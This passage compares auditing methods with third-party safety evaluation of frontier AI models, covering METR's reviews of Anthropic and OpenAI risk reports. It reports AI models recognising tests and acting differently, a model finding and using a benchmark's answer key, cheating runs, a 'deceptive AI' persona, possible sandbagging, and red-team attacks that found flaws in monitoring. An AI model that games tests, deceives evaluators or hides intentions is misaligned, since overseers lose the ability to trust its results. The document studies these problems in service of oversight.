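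Investigators disagreed about how far to blame delegation. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged delegation appropriate and effective, though it wanted unit members to be fully independent when they act for the FAA. The missing information matters to both views because an FAA engineer who also lacked it might have approved MCAS too.

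More testing by the FAA would not necessarily have solved the problem either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reaction times that the FAA ran before letting the plane fly again.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Elias describes the main changes:

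| Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Choice of unit members | From January 2022, the FAA approves or rejects each new person the manufacturer selects |
| Pressure | Supervisors at makers of large airliners may not threaten or harass unit members, or give them other duties that interfere with their FAA work |
| Contact with the FAA | The FAA assigns advisers to units at large manufacturers, and the company may not stop unit members from talking to them |
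| Disclosure | Manufacturers must tell the FAA how automated systems such as autopilots work and can fail, and must report new information |
| Assumptions about pilots | The FAA may not delegate certain safety decisions until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave |

A manufacturer that fails to disclose safety-critical information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of a plane. In 2011, Lion Air ordered 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. Boeing agreed to pay far more than the civil penalty in January 2021, when it settled a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS for over $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines.

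### Delegation to Boeing in 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. That month, the FAA also issued fines of $3,139,319 for safety violations around the time a panel failed in midair on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, as American Machinist reported.

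The FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for individual planes of both models from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). Over the previous eight months, the FAA had seen comparable production quality findings in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. The decision does not let Boeing approve either model's design. The FAA had renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years from June 2025.

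The alternating weeks were a kind of partial re-performance. If Boeing's unit members had been much more lenient than FAA inspectors, they would probably have reported fewer problems. But if Boeing also prepared its planes more carefully for the FAA's weeks, the two effects could have canceled out. Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors could also have overlooked the same defects. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were. The agency plans to keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production itself.

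### Which safeguards can replace re-performance

The two fields suggest four substitutes for running a test again.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the plan in advance | Makes it harder to choose the best result afterward | Boeing changed MCAS late, and the FAA did not fully understand the system |
| Handing over raw data | Lets outsiders redo the analysis | The rules did not require Boeing to share its simulator result |
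| Inspection | Shows whether the records are genuine | IBT invented data for years before the FDA noticed |
| Liability | Makes false statements costly | Punishment came years later, and Monsanto paid $1.4 million for Wright's defense |

The safeguards work best together. Raw data are of limited use if the maker can leave out an unfavorable test, but a list of planned tests would show that one was missing. Inspectors can then check whether the submitted data are real. Liability also discourages makers from hiding or faking results, but only if they expect to be caught.

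The clearest failure was the attempt to make Boeing's unit members independent by having them officially represent the FAA while Boeing still employed them.

### Do these methods depend on legal powers?

The FDA and the FAA can keep a product off the market, inspect the maker's premises and seek penalties for false statements. A private auditor lacks these powers, so the same safeguards might not work in a private audit.

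An auditor can obtain some of these regulators' powers by contract. Before accepting the job, the auditor can insist on seeing the test plans, the raw data and the people who did the work. If the company later refuses, the auditor can decline to give an opinion. But this threat works only if the company needs the opinion, as listed companies do.

Public authorities can also supply powers that private assessors lack. Brundage and colleagues point to the European Union's product safety rules, under which manufacturers test most products themselves and declare that they comply. For high-risk products, an accredited private assessor must also review the design and carry out tests. Government authorities spot-check products and can order recalls or fines, so the assessor doesn't need to. How much of this support AI auditors get depends on the audit laws.

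Legal powers also don't guarantee safety. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit, and that the fleet would have about 15 crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The FAA could have grounded the planes, but it decided that new pilot instructions would control the risk until Boeing changed the software. The second crash happened before Boeing had done so.

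The objection is strongest when a company lies or hides evidence. Government investigators could bring criminal charges over IBT's false reports, but a private auditor who suspects a company of hiding a bad result can't force it to open its files.

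## Where a developer's safety evaluation fits among these rules

The rules for using other people's work in an audit were written for company accounts, and AI auditing has no equivalent. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. The accounting rules can still guide an AI auditor because they depend mainly on who did the work and for whom.

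Suppose a developer concludes that its newest model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. An outside auditor deciding how far to accept that conclusion might find evidence from five sources.

| Source of the evidence | Closest audit category | Where the match is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's team that builds and runs the tests | Managers preparing an estimate | No outside rules define what the estimate should measure |
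| A testing firm that the developer hires | Company's specialist | The firm may be checking the developer's conclusion instead of helping to produce it |
| An internal team that challenges the results | Internal audit | The team may answer to the managers whose decisions it reviews |
| A biologist whom the auditor hires | Auditor's specialist | Biology covers only part of the work |
| A government institute's earlier test | Another auditor | The auditor did not supervise the test, and the institute does not share responsibility for the audit |

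### Testing the five matches

The evaluation team works for the developer, so its result is the company's own estimate of how dangerous the model is. Developers sometimes publish such estimates in risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much risk a model poses. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. An auditor would treat this statement as a claim to test, like the managers' figure for an office building.

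The developer's evaluation team is more like the company's accountants than a company's specialist. The PCAOB reserves the term "company's specialist" for expertise outside accounting and auditing, and in an AI audit, running evaluations is part of the auditor's own field. A virologist who wrote the test questions would be a company's specialist. The evaluation is least like an accounting estimate in its criteria. Accounting rules specify what a building's value should represent, but the developer itself usually decides what "help a novice" means and how much help is too much.

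Developers also bring in outside organizations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception. An auditor who treated one of them as the company's specialist would ask how much the developer can influence its work. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators also face possible conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power. In October 2026, it was still unsettled who should pay evaluators, how much access they should get and whom they should report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

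Access matters because most outside evaluators could see only a model's inputs and outputs, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). Evaluating a model this way is a little like valuing a building from the street. But an evaluator that chooses its own tests and can publish an unwelcome result is more independent than an appraiser who supplies a figure for the accounts.

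Evaluators who work inside a developer are harder to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The evaluators would be as close to the company as internal auditors are, but they might not have the same reporting line to the board.

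An internal challenge team counts as internal audit only if its position protects it from management. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic reviewed that model's abilities. One team ran the evaluations, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticized them, the results went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, and the chief executive made the decision. In this account, the process ends with management. Before using the stress testers' work as internal audit, an auditor would need to know who hires and pays them and whether they can go directly to the board. If their position doesn't protect them from management, their review is one of the company's controls, like the branch manager's Friday check of payments.

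The biologist is the closest match of the five because the auditor chooses, instructs and supervises them. A biologist can judge whether the test questions cover the difficult steps in making a weapon and whether the model's answers would help. But they may not know whether better prompts would have produced better answers, so the auditor also needs someone who does. Few auditors could meet the standard described by Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

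The government institute is the weakest match because it ran its test for its own purposes, months before the audit. Its test is more like the report on a payroll processor's controls, whose coverage each client's auditor has to check. An AI auditor would similarly check that the institute tested the right version of the model, with the right safeguards, for the right danger.

### A proposal for internal audit at AI developers

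*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes a team that would fit the internal audit category better. Its head, the chief audit executive, would propose a plan for the board to approve, and the team would report directly to the board. It could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), and the company's governance, including who may approve a release. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest.

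Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. An in-house team knows the company and keeps sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Members who came from the safety teams might also audit controls they helped design, so they would need a cooling-off period. A fully outsourced team looks more independent and is quicker to set up, but the developer has to share more sensitive information, and the provider may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists as needed.

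The team would need four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organization charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as written procedures and evaluation methods
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)

Technical information is the most dangerous to share, since a thief could use stolen weights to run the model. Limiting access to monitored, timed sessions would reduce the risk. If the developer still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the internal auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

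Timing is another difficulty. High-risk areas usually get an internal audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. They suggest adding continuous automated checks and quick reviews after unexpected events. The reviews would take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance.

The proposal is mainly about informing boards and regulators, but ISA 610 suggests what an external auditor could use. The best candidates are checks that need little judgment: whether the evaluation team ran every planned test, whether it tested the version the developer released, and whether the right people approved the release. The auditor would repeat some of these checks, and would also have to decide independently whether the tests were hard enough and whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

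Mixed staffing could create a shortage of external auditors. CNBC described the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI were turning to as a handful of small groups. A group that helps with a developer's internal audit would be a poor choice for that developer's external audit, because it could be checking its own work.

### No license and no settled method

Even when the categories fit, AI test results are harder to rely on than property valuations. An auditor can check an appraiser's license, but Brundage and colleagues were still recommending in January 2026 that someone set up an accreditation program for AI auditors.

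AI evaluators also agree much less about methods than appraisers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted way to classify what AI systems can do. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. An auditor therefore can't accept a test just because the evaluator followed the usual method.

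### Scores that depend on elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to draw out a model's best performance. A score depends on both the model and this effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation applies only to one testing configuration.

One part of elicitation is how long the model may work. Testers measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text the model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

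| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
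| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The larger gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half the runs, the models also learned whether each answer was right, which a real user might not know. But the pattern held for hacking, which matters more for safety. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models with results were still improving at 50 million tokens.

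The token budget can therefore be a significant assumption, like the yield in the office valuation. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its team reports a score of 42%. If a larger budget would add 12 points, the model would score 54% and exceed the limit. An auditor who repeated the test with the original budget would get about 42% again and might wrongly take that as confirmation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would show how much the score depends on the budget.

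### Models that may recognize a test

Models can behave differently in a test, as employees can when they know an auditor is watching. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, had told its evaluators, "I think you're testing me".

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it has not noticed. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. According to a second post titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but its system card, the technical report published with it, warned that it could often recognize them anyway.

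An auditor needs to know whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes the result, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though this does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers.

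Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot show how differently a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use, so running the same test more times does not solve the problem. For example, one model might never misbehave when a situation looks like a test but misbehave 20% of the time otherwise, while another misbehaves 10% of the time in both. If half the situations look like tests, both models average 10%. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the misbehavior rates in the two kinds of situation.

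The auditor's identity may also affect the result. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organizations. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but an auditor who repeats a developer's test might still get a different result even if neither made a mistake.

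### Models that change after testing

An office building usually changes little between December 31 and January 31, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or change its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 2026. McFadyen and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, report that the later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. An auditor who relied on the institute's initial evaluation would have underestimated the later version, even though both versions had the same name.

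### Why "it can" is easier to prove than "it cannot"

A model that breaks into a practice network without help has shown that it can, so the auditor mainly has to check that the success was genuine. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key. A model can also succeed by luck, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two separate runs.

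A model's failure at a dangerous task proves much less than a success would. Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of attempts. A tester has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing only failures in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance in 500. More attempts make the test more reliable, but they don't make up for poor prompts or missing tools. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with more computing power or better tools may get better results from it.

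Test recognition adds to the asymmetry. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, if a model recognized the test, a finding that it can do something under test conditions still holds, but a finding that its bad behavior stays below a limit may not. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, which exceeds the limit even though the model seemed to pass.

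The developer may also prefer to find that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Evidence that a model is good at hacking or biology can lead to costly safeguards, and evidence of bad behavior can delay a release. Developers don't always prefer a low score, since a model that is good at finding security flaws can also attract customers. But they have more reason to understate a dangerous ability than to overstate it, as companies do with debts. Repeating the developer's failed attempts is like checking the debts already on the books. The auditor learns more by looking for what is missing, such as stronger elicitation or test runs that the developer left out.

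A finding that a model cannot do a task is more believable if the model's score stops rising as the budget grows and different tools do not help. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau can also come from the test's own limits.

The evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a developer can keep a negative conclusion after its tests no longer support it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model sped up a program 427-fold in one experimental setup, above the task's 100-fold threshold. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results because the model too often recognized that it was being tested. According to the post, Anthropic then based its conclusion about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. In audit terms, a staff survey is inquiry, which is not sufficient evidence by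 itself.

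## How outside reviewers have checked AI developers' safety evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that staff survey in two reviews in 2026. It had reviewed safety evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR had no auditing standard to follow for any of this work, but it published accounts of what each developer gave it, what it asked and what it could not confirm, so readers can compare its methods with an auditor's.

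METR accepts no payment for these reviews, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one developer would not hurt it financially as it would hurt an appraiser to lose a client who provides half a year's income. METR still depends on developers for access to unpublished evidence, and a developer unhappy with one review could refuse the next.

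### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial risk report to practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on October 28, 2025, with reviews by its own staff and by METR.

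The report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. Anthropic also described nine ways sabotage could happen and argued that each added little risk.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review officially began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the risk report and the version it planned to publish. METR also received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research,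 which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

Most of the evidence was Anthropic's account of its own work. METR had some independent evidence from having already measured how long a software task, in human working time, the models could complete. It had not made those measurements for this review, which consisted mainly of reading documents and asking questions.

### The assurance checklist

Near the start of its assessment, METR sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions the assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR called the list an assurance checklist and had used a similar one with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. An auditor would call Anthropic's answers written representations.

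Several of the assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. In plain words, METR asked Anthropic to confirm points such as these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
- METR knew about every unusual feature that could make the model much more capable, and had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company.
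- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any stage of its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might be misleading, such as having penalized the model for writing about deception.
- Anthropic was not holding back any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

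The last item is broad but useful. Once a company has confirmed that it left out nothing essential, it can't excuse failing to mention a bad result by saying that nobody asked.

METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, since they might notice errors. METR also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, because agreement from people who could not simply repeat the official answers would be stronger evidence that those answers were right. Anthropic used Slack, its internal chat system, to ask for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and it let METR contact them and other employees privately.

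By the time METR published the review, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence for ten assumptions, especially since few employees would know about all of them.

### Five follow-up questions

After reading the answers and the full report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

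| What METR asked about | What came of it |
|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the systems that monitor its models | Anthropic supplied evidence. METR considered testing the monitors with its own data, but decided that the data did not match what they were looking for |
| A "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, and Anthropic's attempts to remove it | Anthropic supplied evidence |
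| How Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute between models | Anthropic explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| How far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic changed its answer and revised parts of the report |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it | Anthropic stated that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

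The question about training pressure had the most visible effect. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its text without giving them up, which makes harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model has no bad intentions. On the checklist, Anthropic had called the amount of this pressure negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic later published information about this in the system card of a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

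METR did not accuse Anthropic of misleading it. It got the first answer corrected without running a test, simply by asking for details.

The compute estimates are a clearer case of reliance. Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it grows when the developer uses more computers or finds better methods. METR used the estimates to judge how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It described them, and some details about Opus 4.1, as the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. An auditor would have to test the data behind such an estimate or the controls that protect it. METR disclosed that it could do neither directly.

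### What changed between drafts

METR graded its disagreements by severity. A critical issue would probably affect the report's main conclusion. A significant issue made a claim meaningfully less certain but did not change the main conclusion, and a minor issue was very unlikely to matter. These grades are roughly equivalent to materiality, but they are set by judgment instead of an amount of money.

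An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The two sides resolved more issues than the drop suggests, because METR added some of the remaining issues after the earlier draft.

Some of the minor issues concerned relevance. Anthropic had counted the fact that outsiders could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR considered the two almost unrelated. Another issue was elicitation. METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone paid for an elaborate setup, such as one that took 1,000 attempts and chose the most common answer, but it doubted that such a setup would make sabotage likely.

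The three remaining significant issues were harder to settle by correspondence. METR thought Opus 4 might have bad goals without writing about them, and might recognize Anthropic's behavior tests more often than the company assumed. METR also could not see how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

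### The March 2026 review

METR had about two months to review the pilot report. It sent Anthropic a draft review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, after two weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted text on February 11, and METR then asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

The private answers led METR to drop three minor issues and downgrade a significant one. The downgraded issue concerned Anthropic's scan of its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic gave METR more of the results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had done a basic check of those tasks and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest. That check was worth doing because tasks that an automatic scan fails on may be unusual in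 other ways too.

In another answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on one worrying ability had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This answer made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in the report's other experiments.

METR also had its own evidence that did not fit Anthropic's account. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not set up or checked the two sets of runs in the same way. But these results, together with other examples of bad behavior, made METR suspect that Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to catch all similar behavior.

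METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections to Anthropic's reasoning were that Anthropic had not analyzed in depth how much the model's recognition of tests affected its behavior, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. In a summary, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

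Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR removed two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions on March 12 and advised readers to use the review of the original. Readers could therefore see how strong Anthropic's argument had been before an outsider helped improve it.

Direct testing can reveal flaws that a reviewer might miss through reading and correspondence alone. In the March review, METR recommended that people deliberately attack Anthropic's monitoring and other checks to find their weaknesses. Two weeks later, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood Research employee, had also found new vulnerabilities.

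### The May 2026 review and the staff survey

Anthropic had also published a broader risk report, dated February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The main concern is that AI able to do researchers' work could speed up the creation of still more capable AI. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability were no longer hard enough for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on the staff survey. It had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools, and reported that none thought it could.

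In March, METR had already objected to Anthropic's reliance on this small survey, which it did not think would reliably reveal worrying new abilities. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey's questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations. METR found several weaknesses:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
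- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule the danger level in or out. A heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees had at first given a higher answer, three choosing "likely" and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant.
- One of the five never directly answered the question afterward, and Anthropic counted this as a no.

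Before the follow-up, 11 of the 16 respondents had chosen "unlikely". Afterward, 15 had, and one had given no direct answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only on the unwelcome answers creates a bias even if everyone is honest. Some of the 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them whether they had. An auditor who rechecked only a company's failed tests would likewise find errors in only one direction.

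METR had another reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2025) let software developers use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI made them faster, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work.

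METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace its researchers, but even without full replacement, progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

Anthropic planned to correct its description of the missing answer, so METR removed that issue when it updated its review. The correction made the description of the survey accurate, but the survey was still weak.

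METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that without other evidence METR would probably have disagreed with it. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests pointed to a lower risk and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

Similarly, an auditor may use the later sale of a building to judge its valuation. Months of public use are reasonable evidence about an ability that many customers would notice and talk about, but weaker evidence about rare or hidden behavior. This evidence appeared only after the release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

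### Advising OpenAI before it finished testing

Reviewers can accomplish more if they see a test while the developer can still change it. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI found that the unmodified model stayed below its thresholds for "High" capability. OpenAI also retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach those thresholds in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

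METR advised OpenAI on its method but did not run the experiments (METR, 2025). OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a preliminary trial on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI wanted only suggestions relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

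METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight and considered one more only partly addressed.

| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation) | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

One urgent recommendation from METR was to run extra checks on a biology test called ProtocolQA. Its result seemed especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert score. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version, which suggests that checking can make a model look less dangerous as well as more.

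METR had less success when it asked what result would count as "High". OpenAI first replied that it decides this through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not check the results against the thresholds the way the FDA can check a drug trial against its filed plan. It could judge whether the experiments were demanding enough, but not whether the model had passed.

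This kind of advice takes little effort and comes early enough to be useful, but METR would face a self-review threat if it later audited the same experiments.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In May, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking how much AI might speed up research without replacing researchers. Later that year, METR tried to measure this speedup, and on November 5 it published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

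This assessment went beyond reviewing a written argument. METR made its own estimate, much as an auditor can value a building independently instead of checking the company's appraisal. But nearly all the data came from Anthropic. METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their description of what they received. It included:

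- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and graded answers
- past data on computing power and on improvements in training methods
- staff numbers, internal surveys and records of code written
- about 15 interviews with key employees, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees who knew the subject especially well and who collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that the company under review supplied the figures and helped interpret them.

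METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. It found that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment was more cautious than this calculation. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of METR's reasons. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR's team disagreed about some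 of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR, which had access to unreleased models, produced a higher estimate because it included newer models, Infobae reports. The choice of models affected the estimate, as the choice of sales affected the office valuation.

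METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in individual productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

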